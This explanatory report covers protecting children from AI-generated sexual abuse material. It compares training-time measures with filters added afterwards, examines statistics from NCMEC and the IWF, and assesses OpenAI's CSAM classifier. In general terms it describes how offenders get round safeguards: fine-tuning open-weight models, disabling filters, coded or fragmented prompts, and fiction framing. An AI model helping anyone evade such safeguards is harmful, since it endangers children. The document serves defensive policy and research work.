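# Protecting children through how AI models are trained, and the limits of filters added afterwards

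## What child protection means for a general-purpose AI model

A general-purpose AI model is a program that a developer trains on a very large amount of text, images or both. People use it for many purposes, including some the developer never planned. Researchers also call it a foundation model because others adapt it and build products on it. The two kinds that matter most for child safety are language models, which write and hold conversations, and text-to-image models, which turn a written description (a prompt) into a picture.

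Developers can protect children by changing the model itself or by putting filters around it. They can change the model through the data it learns from, the way they train it, or edits to its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). Filters leave the model unchanged and check what goes in and what comes out.

"Child protection" covers two aims that are easy to confuse. One is to stop a model from helping people who abuse children, whether by producing sexual images of a child or by advising someone on how to approach one. The other is to make the model safe for children who use it, for instance by ensuring that a chatbot does not start a sexual conversation with a thirteen-year-old.

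These aims call for different treatment. An abuse image is harmful whoever asks for it, so developers don't need to preserve a model's ability to make one for ordinary users. A frank answer about sex may suit an adult but be wrong for a young child, so the model has to respond differently to each, even though the user's age is usually unknown. Removing all knowledge of sex from the model could also hurt children, since a child being groomed by an adult may need a model that can recognise the grooming.

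Sometimes the person misusing the model is a minor too. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) cites a survey in which one in ten minors knew of peers who had used generative AI to make explicit images of other children.

### How developers build a model, and where protection can act

Building either kind of model involves collecting data, pretraining, some later training, and release.

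To train a text-to-image model, the developer collects captioned pictures, often billions of them. Much of this data comes from the web with minimal cleaning (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, *Position*, 2026), and investigators have found abuse images in popular training sets. In pretraining, the developer adds random noise to each picture and trains the model to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. Training adjusts the weights θ to minimise the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖², where ε is the noise, x_t is the picture after t steps of added noise, c is the caption, and ε_θ is the model's prediction of the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the prompt. A model that works this way is called a diffusion model, the dominant type for synthetic images.

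That formula does not distinguish harmless pictures from harmful ones. The model learns whatever helps it predict the noise. It can also combine things it saw only separately, such as ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography. Researchers call this concept composition. Because of it, a model can be capable of producing abuse images even if its training set contained none.

A language model goes through the same stages with text. The developer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it, by minimising the average of −log p_θ(next token | preceding tokens). The resulting model continues any text in the manner of its training data. The developer then turns it into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and on judgements of its answers. In this stage it learns to decline certain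 requests. Text-to-image models can also go through further training on a smaller set of pictures. Further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data is called fine-tuning.

Upstream protection means any measure taken before release that changes what the model learns or how it behaves. During data collection, developers can look for known abuse files by hash matching, which compares each file's digital fingerprint with a list of those from known material. They can look for previously unidentified abuse files with a classifier, a model that assigns content to a category. They can also leave out whole categories of lawful images to make harmful combinations harder to learn. After pretraining, they can train the model to refuse harmful requests, or change its weights so that it no longer produces a chosen concept.

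A downstream filter is a separate program around the finished model. It may check the prompt before the model receives it, or the output before the user sees it, without changing what the model can do. Kale and colleagues list further measures at this stage, such as a way for users to report a bad output, and messages that direct people who try to generate illegal content towards help. Before release, developers normally attack their own models to look for failures. They mostly cannot do this directly for abuse imagery, because intentionally generating it is a crime in the United States.

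### Closed and open weights

Which of these measures stay in place depends on how the developer releases the model. People can use a closed-weight model only through the developer's service, which runs on the developer's own machines. The developer can therefore filter every prompt and output, suspend accounts, report offenders, and fix the model when someone finds a vulnerability.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on a private computer and change it. Users can switch off any filter supplied with the model, because the filter is separate software. Nobody else sees their prompts, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that no central authority can restrict what people do with the model after they download it. Kale and colleagues also conclude that moderation is not feasible in this setting.

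Only the protection inside an open-weight model's weights comes with the download, and users can remove even that by fine-tuning the model. Most users fine-tune for innocent reasons, such as imitating a painting style, but offenders fine-tune models on abuse images or on pictures of one particular child. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report evidence that choosing training data carefully makes a model harder to corrupt in this way, but add that determined fine-tuning can still undo the protection. How much harder it becomes is one of the main empirical questions about upstream protection.

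### What counts as abuse material

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is imagery that shows the sexual abuse or sexualisation of anyone under 18. Investigators prefer this term to "child pornography", which implies consent, as explained in *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026) by Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to fight child sexual abuse.

AI-generated CSAM is child sexual abuse material made or altered with a generative model, whether or not a real child is recognisable in it. It includes depictions of a wholly invented child, an innocent photograph that has been "nudified" (altered with software to remove the clothing), a known victim's face in a new scene, and an old abuse image made more severe. Some writers reserve the term "AI-manipulated" for material that starts from a real picture. The broader definition is more useful here because one model can often both create and alter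 images, and investigators frequently cannot tell whether an image began as a real picture.

Laws on generated abuse imagery vary by country. In the United Kingdom, a realistic generated image usually counts as a "pseudo-photograph". The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet defines this as any image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. Making, possessing or distributing an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child is a crime. Drawings and cartoons are covered by a separate offence on "prohibited images". The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that monitors abuse material worldwide, noted in a review of its 2025 figures that generated abuse imagery was not illegal in every European Union member state. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* is also the source of most of the British figures for that year.

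### How generated material harms real children

Synthetic abuse images often depict real children. This is the most direct reply to people who argue that such images have no victim, a few of whom also suggest that the images could divert offenders from real children. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child exploitation, counts more than 275 direct victims of generated material identified in 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. Offenders also target survivors of earlier abuse. The UK government cites the Internet Watch Foundation's (IWF) discovery of adapted models that reproduce the likeness of 128 named victims. Offenders can still produce new images of these victims' abuse, even though it may have ended years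 ago.

Offenders can also use AI to blackmail children. An offender who wanted to extort a child used to have to persuade the child to send a real nude picture. NCMEC has seen cases in which the child refused and the offender generated an explicit image instead, then used it to demand real ones. Estimates of how common this is vary. Kale and colleagues cite a study in which 13% of US victims of sexual extortion said the perpetrator had used AI to make the blackmail material. Ó Ciardha and colleagues give a figure of 11% for threats with fabricated imagery, among reports of financial extortion where analysts could identify the tactics. Kale and colleagues also cite an Australian survey of young people that puts the share at 41%, but that question covered any digital manipulation, so the lower figures are safer to quote for AI.

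Generated abuse images can harm children who appear in none of them, by delaying the identification of victims. Investigators give priority to abuse images they have not seen before, because a new image may show a child whom someone is abusing now. A newly generated image matches no fingerprint on any list, so it joins the same queue. Even when software labels a file as generated, investigators cannot set it aside because, as Thorn notes, it could still depict a real child suffering abuse. This harm is inferred from how investigators work, and it would be very hard to count the children found late because of it.

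Ó Ciardha and colleagues add that the material may affect the people who view it, by making abuse seem normal and by drawing in people with a sexual interest in children who would otherwise have held back. They present much of this as potential harm. The identified victims and the extortion cases justify prevention even without it.

### How much there is

The best recent counts come from the IWF, whose analysts assess each image against UK law. In the first half of 2026 they judged 6,310 AI-generated images to be criminal, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). That figure covers only still images, as InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) notes.

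The sharp rise in video in 2025 affects the comparison. The IWF found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos that year, against 13 in 2024. Its 2025 total for criminal images and videos was 8,029, so 4,586 were still images. The two-year total was 15,036 files, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them stills. The number of still images therefore fell in 2025 before it rose in 2026, and "40% more" starts from a low year. The increase is still real, since six months of 2026 brought in about nine-tenths as many images as all of 2024. The IWF warns that its totals depend partly on where its analysts search and what the public reports, and its analysts think some offenders moved from stills to video as new video models appeared.

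In November 2026, Thorn described AI-generated material as still a small share of all CSAM, but warned that its rapid growth could overwhelm the systems that protect children.

Reports from children have also risen. Report Remove, a British service that helps young people get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about images the child believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of these images may have been made with other editing tools.

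The American figures are far larger and harder to interpret. NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, to which US companies must report suspected abuse material once they become aware of it. It recorded 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. These figures count reports, not victims or images. Most of the 2025 reports do not concern generated material. More than 1.1 million came from Amazon AI Services and, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, related to possible CSAM detected in AI training datasets. The rest divide roughly as follows.

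| Reports in 2025 | What they concern |
|---|---|
| more than 1.1 million | Possible CSAM that Amazon detected in training data |
| more than 12,000 | CSAM that other companies said they had found in training data |
| more than 7,000 | Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM |
| more than 30,000 | Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt |
| more than 145,000 | Users applying AI to a CSAM file, with no text prompt included |
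| more than 3,000 | Other exploitation involving AI, such as through chat |
| more than 133,000 | Some link to AI, but too little information to know what it was |

About three-quarters of the 1.5 million reports, then, concern training data. The reporting form had a single checkbox marked "Generative AI", and Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies ticked it for very different things, and that for half a year journalists and legislators took Amazon's reports as evidence of a flood of generated images. Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It had been comparing training files with fingerprints of known CSAM, and had deliberately set a loose threshold that produced many false matches. NCMEC could not check the matches because the reports contained neither the files nor their fingerprints. The 1.1 million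 figure is therefore not a count of abuse images in Amazon's data.

With that in mind, most of the conflicting totals fall into place:

- "More than 400,000" for 2025, which appears on a later version of the page, NCMEC's *Generative AI*, seems to be the same total without Amazon. Growth of about 8,400% since 2023 follows from setting it against the 4,700. The categories in the table account for only some 330,000 of it, and the published breakdown does not explain the remainder.
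- For the first half of 2025 alone, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) has 440,419 reports, while the *New York Times* had 485,000. About 380,000 of the newspaper's figure came from Amazon.
- Kale and colleagues set 440,000 against "7,000 reports in 2023-2024". The smaller number matches NCMEC's count of 6,835 for the first half of 2024 only, so the comparison is wrong as printed.

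The most useful American figure for misuse is probably the 182,000 reports that NCMEC describes as offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-made material. This is the sum of the third, fourth and fifth rows of the table. It needs careful reading because most of the reports, 145,000, involve someone applying AI to an existing abuse file, and the category does not establish how often this produced a new image. Pfefferkorn, writing before this breakdown appeared, concluded that reports of generated material were "very low-volume". That was a fair correction of the headlines, though it is hard to reconcile with 182,000 reports.

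NCMEC reports that its staff labeled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025, while the companies that submitted files had flagged just over 11,000. Companies submitted 61.8 million files of all kinds in 2025 alone.

All these counts miss part of the problem. Companies file more than 99% of CyberTipline reports, and a company can report only what passes through its service. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer appears in the figures only if the resulting pictures later turn up online or in a police search. Hotlines count imagery and offences, so their totals contain almost no information about how models treat the children who talk to them.

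## The argument for acting during training

Child-safety groups, researchers and governments have all argued that developers should protect children while they build a model. They seldom state the whole argument in one place, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A filter outside the model leaves the harmful ability in place.
2. Restoring an ability that a model never learned costs more than removing a filter.
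3. Developers can withhold the ability without losing much legitimate use.
4. A few developers made the models behind most misuse, so they are the best place to act.

Therefore, protection belongs in training.

"Training" here includes choosing the data, setting the training objective and changing the weights before release. Acting during training doesn't rule out filters, since a developer can do both. It matters most for open-weight models, because users can delete the filter. If the filter around a closed-weight model works well, it matters less that the model can still produce harmful material.

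### What would support or defeat the first three premises

A filter is separate software, so almost by definition it leaves the model's harmful ability in place. Cases where people switch off a filter, or get past it, and obtain harmful output from the same model would support this premise. Whether the remaining ability matters is more open to dispute. If the filters around closed services almost never failed, the argument would apply only to open-weight models.

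Researchers can test whether a missing ability is harder to restore than a filter is to remove by training a model without some concept and measuring how much further training it takes to add it. Deleting a filter takes almost no effort. The premise fails if a little fine-tuning is enough to restore the ability, or if the model gains it anyway through concept composition. It also weakens if one skilled person can restore the ability and share the result, because everyone else then only has to download it. This already happens with adult content. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that one model-sharing platform hosts thousands of small add-ons that improve video models or specialise them for sexual material. The difficulty of getting a model with the ability therefore depends partly on how hard it is to find a modified copy.

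The premise about legitimate use would gain support if a model trained without the harmful material did ordinary work about as well as one trained with it. Worse pictures of children or medical subjects would count against it, as would a language model that could no longer recognise grooming. The hardest conflict concerns lawful sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues point out that making consensual adult imagery requires the same abilities as making abusive imagery, or very similar ones. How easily people accept the premise will depend on whether they see the loss of adult content as trivial or as a restriction on free expression.

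### Do a few models account for most misuse?

In October 2025, Kamachee and colleagues picked ten popular families of open-weight video models, counting one developer's model and every modified copy of it as a family. They counted search results for each family in three places: six Reddit forums (three for general AI art and three for sexual content), a large model-sharing platform and an archive of its models, and the videos on that platform.

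| What they counted | Leading families | Their share of sexual results | Their share of other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on Reddit | two | 86% | 40% |
| Models on the platform and archive | two | 78% | 65% |
| Videos on the platform | one | 94% | 91% |

One or two families account for more than three-quarters of the sexual results in every count. The exact percentages are less reliable than this pattern. The leading pair on Reddit differs from the leading pair among the models, and the video count has figures for only four of the ten families.

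The last column shows how much of this is due to popularity. The family with 94% of the sexual videos also has 91% of the other videos, so people seem to use it for sexual content mainly because they use it for everything. Reddit is the only place where the leading families have a far larger share of sexual results than of ordinary ones. Popularity doesn't weaken the premise, because the developer of a model that most people use still makes decisions that affect most of the misuse. But the figures are weak evidence that these developers were more careless than others.

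A bigger weakness is that the study counted sexual content in general, not abuse imagery, and assumed that people use the same models for both. The researchers had little choice, given the legal and ethical hazards of searching for abuse imagery, but offenders may choose their tools differently. The study also covered only English-language platforms and left out videos made by using extra tools to animate an image generator's pictures, although the researchers say these are a substantial fraction of AI videos online. Kale and colleagues state that most AI-generated abuse material derives from open-source models, which fits the premise but doesn't establish how few developers are involved.

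People can also misuse closed-weight models on a large scale. In late December 2025, after Kamachee and colleagues had collected their main data, users of one closed-weight service began making sexualised images of people without their consent. An analysis they cite put the peak at 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. One developer's choices led to this as well, but the service ran on the developer's own machines, so better filters might have been enough to stop it.

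Misuse may be concentrated in a few models, but the platforms that distribute modified models are also few, so concentration alone does not make developers the best place to act. In May 2026 the same researchers searched two of these platforms for words often associated with non-consensual imagery and found more than 29,000 models, although a suggestive name does not prove what a model is for. Developers have the advantage that they can act before any copies exist, while platforms have trouble controlling copies. When one platform banned models that imitate real people in May 2025, users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to another, where some stayed available for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

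Acting during training does not guarantee success. The developer of the model family with the highest video count had reported, in one sentence and without details, that it filtered inappropriate content out of all its training data. Kamachee and colleagues infer from the model's popularity for sexual content that the filtering was not a strong safeguard. They found some mention of such filtering for only two of the ten families, and for none did they find any mention of testing whether fine-tuning could make the model produce sexual content.

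The evidence therefore supports the premise that a few developers' decisions affect a large share of misuse. Whether developers are also the best place to act depends on whether their training methods work.

### The objection that unsafe models are already public

People have already downloaded capable models that lack this protection, and nobody can recall them. If one developer withholds an ability, offenders can use another developer's model. On this view, the careful developer makes a sacrifice without protecting anyone.

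Kamachee and colleagues reply that incomplete protection can still reduce harm, because many people give up when something becomes more difficult. They compare this to online piracy, citing research which found that removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined users could still find pirated films. They add that many of the people who make sexual deepfakes are minors with little technical skill, so a modest obstacle may stop them.

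The comparison with piracy is loose, because people have to search again for each new pirated film but can use a downloaded model indefinitely. Offenders also work together, as Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) describes, so one skilled person can help many others. Friction will probably be most effective against a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate and least effective against an organised group.

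A better reply to the objection is that offenders want newer models. The IWF's analysts think some offenders moved from stills to video in 2025 as new video models appeared. The older image models were still available, so they evidently did not satisfy everyone. The objection is correct about models that are already public, but it is much weaker against protecting the next generation, whose developers can still decide what to withhold.

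### Who accepts the argument, and how much of it

Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit that works on responsible technology, are the main advocates of building protection in early. In their 2024 paper, they point out that engineers considered technical attacks throughout the internet's development, but its use to harm children did not enter the wider debate until the 1990s, by which time people were already using it to spread abuse material. Thorn wants AI companies to avoid repeating this delay, and addresses them first because they have the most opportunity to act early and at scale. The two groups call their measures "one piece" of a response that also needs police, governments and services for survivors.

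The British government used similar language about a law it announced in November 2025, which would let approved organisations test whether models can produce child abuse imagery. In the government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said the law would make AI systems "safe at the source", with child safety "not bolted on as an afterthought". But the law concerns testing, and a developer whose model fails a test could respond by adding a filter. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British child-protection charity, welcomed the law but wanted testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* (2025).

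The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is more cautious than the minister. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* warns that checking base models before release cannot fully prevent misuse, and that offenders will keep trying to misuse models afterwards, particularly open-weight models they run on their own computers. It calls for action on how developers train models, how platforms distribute them and how people use them.

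Companies often favour several layers of defence. McDowell (2026), in *Our Approach to Child Safety*, describes safeguards at every level at Runway, a company that makes video-generation tools. The most detailed recent example is OpenAI's Child Safety Blueprint of April 2026. In OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), the company asks for updated state laws, better reports to investigators and safeguards in AI systems. It recommends five safeguards:

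- detecting attempts at exploitation
- refusing prohibited requests and slowing down users who seem to have exploitative intent
- human review of serious cases
- labelling material as AI-generated, suspected or unknown
- monitoring new patterns of misuse and adapting to them

None of these concerns training data, although OpenAI has separately committed to cleaning its data. In the foreword, two state attorneys general, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah, wrote that getting prevention right "upstream" is the industry's most valuable investment in child safety. They praise detection, refusal and human oversight, so by "upstream" they seem to mean before harm occurs. A filter can also act before harm occurs, so their statement is weak support for acting during training.

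In its *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), the American children's advocacy group Fairplay called the blueprint "half-measures" that left out a whole range of harms. OpenAI continued this approach in November, when it released a tool to detect abuse material along with guidance for developers and support for investigators, as described in its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

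Advocates of open models argue that open weights keep power from concentrating in a few companies and let outside researchers study safety. Kamachee and colleagues accept both points, and maintain that developers can greatly reduce abuse without a ban on powerful open models. Protection during training could therefore suit these advocates better than limits on release, though they would have more reason to object if it removed abilities that lawful users value.

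Kale and colleagues describe another view, without naming anyone who holds it. Its supporters would prioritize spending on teaching children and parents about online risks, on victim services, and on criminal law and platform liability. They fear that new technical safeguards will make people wrongly believe technology can solve the problem. Kale and colleagues answer that policy and technical work need each other, which is reasonable but does not settle which should get more money. Even if all four premises are true, the same money might protect more children if spent on these other measures.

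### What companies have promised and what they report

In April 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human published the Safety by Design principles, a set of voluntary commitments on how companies develop, deploy and maintain generative AI. Thorn (2024) lists ten companies that signed at the start: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke joined in July. Hugging Face, a large model-sharing platform, helped to write the accompanying paper but is not on the list. Most of the companies behind the ten video model families that Kamachee and colleagues studied are not on it either, so the commitments do not cover many of the developers described in the fourth premise.

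On training data, the signatories promised to:

- avoid sources known to carry a risk of abuse material, or reduce that risk
- detect and remove abuse material, and report confirmed cases to the authorities
- address the risk of having depictions of children alongside adult sexual content in data for image, video and audio generators

They also promised to test throughout development, within the law, whether their models can produce abuse material, and to use the results in further training. Only the commitment about children and adult content deals with concept composition. It is also the vaguest, because a company can "address" a risk without separating the two kinds of material.

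Thorn reviewed the first year in October 2025. In *Safety by Design*, Portnoff and Simpson (2025) collected companies' own accounts through a survey and some interviews, or linked to reports the companies had already published. Thorn audited none of this. The companies reported the following about training data.

| Company | What it reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It was setting up hash matching, and had begun to filter sexual content out of images collected from the web |
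| Google | It used hash matching and classifiers, and in 2025 found abuse material in datasets before training and reported it |
| Meta | It filtered its data, except where people had reviewed all of it or the source platform had standard protections |
| Metaphysic | Staff reviewed every item, and software separated sexual content from depictions of children |
| Mistral AI | It used classifiers to remove all nudity from images, and avoided certain websites |
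| OpenAI | It took steps to remove abuse material and other harmful content |
| Civitai and Invoke | They trained no models of their own |

Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI relied on their existing reports. Metaphysic was the only company to describe separating depictions of children from sexual content. It makes visual effects from footage that film studios supply. That footage is much easier to clean than billions of web images, but Metaphysic still found it difficult to estimate ages. Mistral AI and Anthropic described removing sexual images more broadly, which can serve the same purpose, but neither offered an image generator of its own during the reporting period.

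Companies could also choose whether Portnoff and Simpson compared their actions with their promises. For training data, the review reports results for three companies and found no gap between actions and promises at any of them, but two of the three, Civitai and Invoke, had no training data to clean. The review is therefore a useful record of what companies were willing to say, but poor evidence that the largest developers kept their promises.

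Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) concludes that removing abuse material from training data isn't enough, that more companies need a way to deal with concept composition, and that open-weight models need the same safeguards as closed ones. Most of the achievements it lists for the year came after training, such as blocking hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content and removing hundreds of abusive models from platforms. For training itself, it reports only that companies filtered "multiple" datasets.

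No second annual review appears to have followed in 2026. In December 2025, Thorn and AISI published a protocol that builds on the principles and adds new practices (Thorn, 2025). Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a parliamentary question in January 2026 about whether the government would make the protocol mandatory for all AI developers. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that abuse material is already banned and that online services have a duty to find and remove it.

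## What filters added after training can and cannot do

Most of the child-safety work that companies have reported happens after training, in filters around a finished model. A closed service usually runs several of them. For example, when someone uploads a photograph and asks the model to change it, one program compares the photograph with known abuse images, another estimates whether it shows abuse that no hotline has yet seen, another checks the request, and another checks the result before the user sees it. The service also keeps a record of each account's past activity. How much protection has to come from training depends on what gets past all of these.

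### Hash matching

Hash matching begins with analysts at a hotline such as NCMEC or the IWF, who look at a file and confirm that it shows abuse. Software then computes the file's fingerprint, or hash, and the hotline adds it to a list. Companies receive the hashes but not the pictures, so they can search for abuse images without possessing any.

The simplest kind of hash identifies only exact copies, because changing a single pixel changes the whole hash. Services therefore prefer perceptual hashing, which gives similar pictures similar hashes. One common design shrinks the picture, discards the colour and records the broad pattern of light and dark as a string of ones and zeros. When a user uploads an image, the service computes its hash and counts the positions at which it differs from each hash on the list. If any count is at or below a chosen threshold, the service treats the image as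 a match. According to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for software developers, this still works after someone resizes or compresses the file.

A higher T catches more altered copies but also matches more innocent pictures. In an extreme case, Amazon deliberately used a loose threshold when it searched its training data in 2025, and got many false matches.

Hash matching is nearly useless for checking what an image generator produces, because a newly generated image matches nothing on any list. It works much better on uploads, where offenders may submit old abuse images to alter. Developers can also run it over their training data. Once an analyst has confirmed that a generated image is abuse material, hash matching can slow its spread. NCMEC now offers companies a separate list of hashes for generated abuse material.

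### Classifiers

A classifier can flag a picture that nobody has seen before. Its developers train it on labelled examples until it separates abuse images from other images reasonably well. The software turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its contents, and computes a score from the embedding, usually between 0 and 1. The service flags every picture that scores above a threshold. According to Hive's *CSAM Detection*, one commercial supplier permanently deletes the picture once it has the embedding, so that it never stores abuse material.

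The classifier's score is only an estimate. Some images are hard for people to judge too, such as those of a seventeen-year-old who looks adult or an adult who looks young, or a parent's photograph of a child in the bath. An invented person in a generated image has no true age, so both the classifier and the human reviewer can go only by appearance. Good training examples are also scarce, because possessing them is a crime in most countries.

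Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more abuse images but also wrongly flags more innocent ones. The true positive rate is the share of abuse images the classifier catches, and the false positive rate is the share of other images it wrongly flags. To estimate how many of its flags will be correct, a safety team also needs to know how common abuse images are.

### Why most flags can be wrong

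In a hypothetical service, 100 of ten million images are abuse images. The classifier has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

The filter catches 95 of the 100 abuse images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 images, which is about 10,000. The safety team receives about 10,095 flags, of which 95 (0.94%) are correct. Reviewers have to look at about 106 flagged images for each abuse image they find.

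In general, if p is the share of images that show abuse, t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate, then the share of flags that are correct is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Engineers call this share the classifier's precision. When p is very small, the false positives, which are the second term of the denominator, far outnumber the true positives. The table changes one number at a time.

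| Illustrative case, ten million images | Abuse images caught | Innocent images flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| True positive rate rises to 100% | 100 | about 10,000 | 1.0% |
| False positive rate falls to 0.01% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 10,000 abuse images instead of 100 | 9,500 | about 10,000 | 49% |

Making a classifier catch every abuse image barely improves its precision, while cutting its false alarms to a tenth improves precision about ninefold. The same classifier also performs very differently on a service where abuse images are a hundred times more common.

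A service that reported every flag automatically would send about 10,000 innocent pictures to a hotline, many of them private, and might close the accounts of the people who uploaded them. Companies therefore have people review the classifier's flags before reporting them. OpenAI advises developers to send reviewers the high-confidence or high-severity flags. This keeps the workload manageable, but reviewers may then never see an abuse image with a middling score.

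### What OpenAI measured

Companies have used such classifiers for years but have published very little about how well they work. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) released one with a model card, a document that describes how a model was built, how it performs and where it is weak. It was the first model card for a CSAM classifier, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST makes free safety software and connected its review tool to the classifier for the launch.

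OpenAI trained and tested the classifier with help from NCMEC, which gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases. The classifier produces a separate signal for whether an abuse image may be AI-generated. OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations that apply and can show they have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images users had uploaded to its own products, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abuse images. OpenAI also said that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from the first estimate, because finding the same number of abuse images with 52% as many flags makes each flagged image 1/0.52, or about 1.9, times as likely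 to show abuse.

The improvement is therefore in false positives, where the worked example suggests it is needed. Reviewers could do the same work while seeing about half as many flagged pictures. But the comparison does not show how many abuse images both tools miss.

Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results of their own:

- At fal, which runs generative models for other developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material.
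- At invideo AI, which makes a video-creation tool, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
- SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

These figures each measure something different. The 72% is precision for only the highest-scoring flags, so many images could still have been missed. The 90% is a true positive rate for one kind of material. The one-in-four figure depends on invideo AI's rules for banning people as well as on the classifier.

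OpenAI also measured performance by the apparent age, race and sex of the child. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, highlighted the most troubling result, which was that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The classifier therefore missed about 39% of the images tagged Black, roughly two and a half to four times the miss rate for the other groups. If the test images resemble those in circulation, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

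Rodriguez and colleagues still think the card advances child safety, because a safety team must know where a tool fails before it can set thresholds and plan human review. They want OpenAI to find the cause of the gap and show improvement. Based on earlier research on text moderation and image filtering, they also expect similar gaps in other companies' classifiers, but nobody can check this until those companies publish comparable figures. One complication is that the tags follow US racial categories, which don't measure appearance directly.

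The classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, according to OpenAI, which has not tested it on video even though generated abuse videos have multiplied. OpenAI also warns that precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. As the worked example shows, precision depends on the share of abuse images, which is usually far higher in a test set than in ordinary uploads.

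The assessment by Rodriguez and colleagues is not wholly independent, since one of them, Camille François, works at ROOST. OpenAI itself has called for shared, independent benchmarks for detection systems. ROOST has begun research on how accurate such tools are. Rebecca Portnoff, who co-wrote several of the studies discussed earlier, leads that research.

### Prompt filters and output filters

The simplest prompt filter checks a request against a list of blocked words. The IWF advises companies on which keywords and web addresses to block. A text classifier scores the whole request, so it can catch harmful requests that contain no listed word. A more recent type of filter uses a language model to reason about whether a written policy forbids the request.

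Prompt filters miss requests whose meaning depends on something outside the text. Offenders use coded language, spread a request over several messages or present it as fiction. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports attempts to obtain sexual stories and role-play involving minors, some from users who also uploaded abuse material. OpenAI responded with classifiers that consider context, and with expert reviewers who look at a conversation only after a classifier has flagged it. Image editing creates a related problem, because the written instruction may be unremarkable while the harm lies in the photograph that comes with it.

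Blocking too much also does harm. A child who describes abuse to a chatbot, or a parent who asks about warning signs, may use the same words as an offender. A blocklist cannot separate their messages from an offender's, and a child who gets a refusal may not ask again.

An output filter examines the result, so the wording of the user's request doesn't matter, and the filter can catch a sexual image that the user never asked for. For pictures, the filter is normally a classifier and makes the same kinds of errors as other classifiers. Developers also need a filter that covers the right material. OpenAI's general moderation tool, for instance, has a category for sexual content involving minors, but that category covers only text, and OpenAI tells developers not to use the tool as a substitute for dedicated CSAM detection.

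An output filter that checks each reply separately can miss harm that builds up slowly over a conversation. Safeguards can also weaken during long chats with teenagers.

Checking everything takes computing power. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that in some of OpenAI's recent launches, as much as 16% of all the computing went to a model that reasons about the company's safety policies. A small company may be unable or unwilling to spend that much on computing.

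Several filters in a row catch more than one does, but less than a simple calculation suggests. Suppose a prompt filter and an output filter each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their errors were independent, only 1% would get past both. In practice the errors overlap, so more get through. Someone who has learned to get past one filter will also try to get past the other, and two image classifiers trained on similar data are likely to make mistakes about the same children.

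### Account monitoring

Account monitoring looks for patterns over time. The service links every upload and request to an account, counts violations, and warns, restricts or bans the user. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can send the company a scrambled identifier for each of their users. OpenAI can then trace abuse to one person without learning that person's name or cutting off the product's other users.

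OpenAI's stated policy in 2025 was to ban and report anyone who tried to upload or generate abuse material. In November 2026 it added a milder step for people who try to find such material through ChatGPT. OpenAI shows them a warning that explains the consequences and points them towards help, removes the conversation, and suspends their access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. Newsroom America reported that the company took advice from abuse prevention specialists, including Ó Ciardha.

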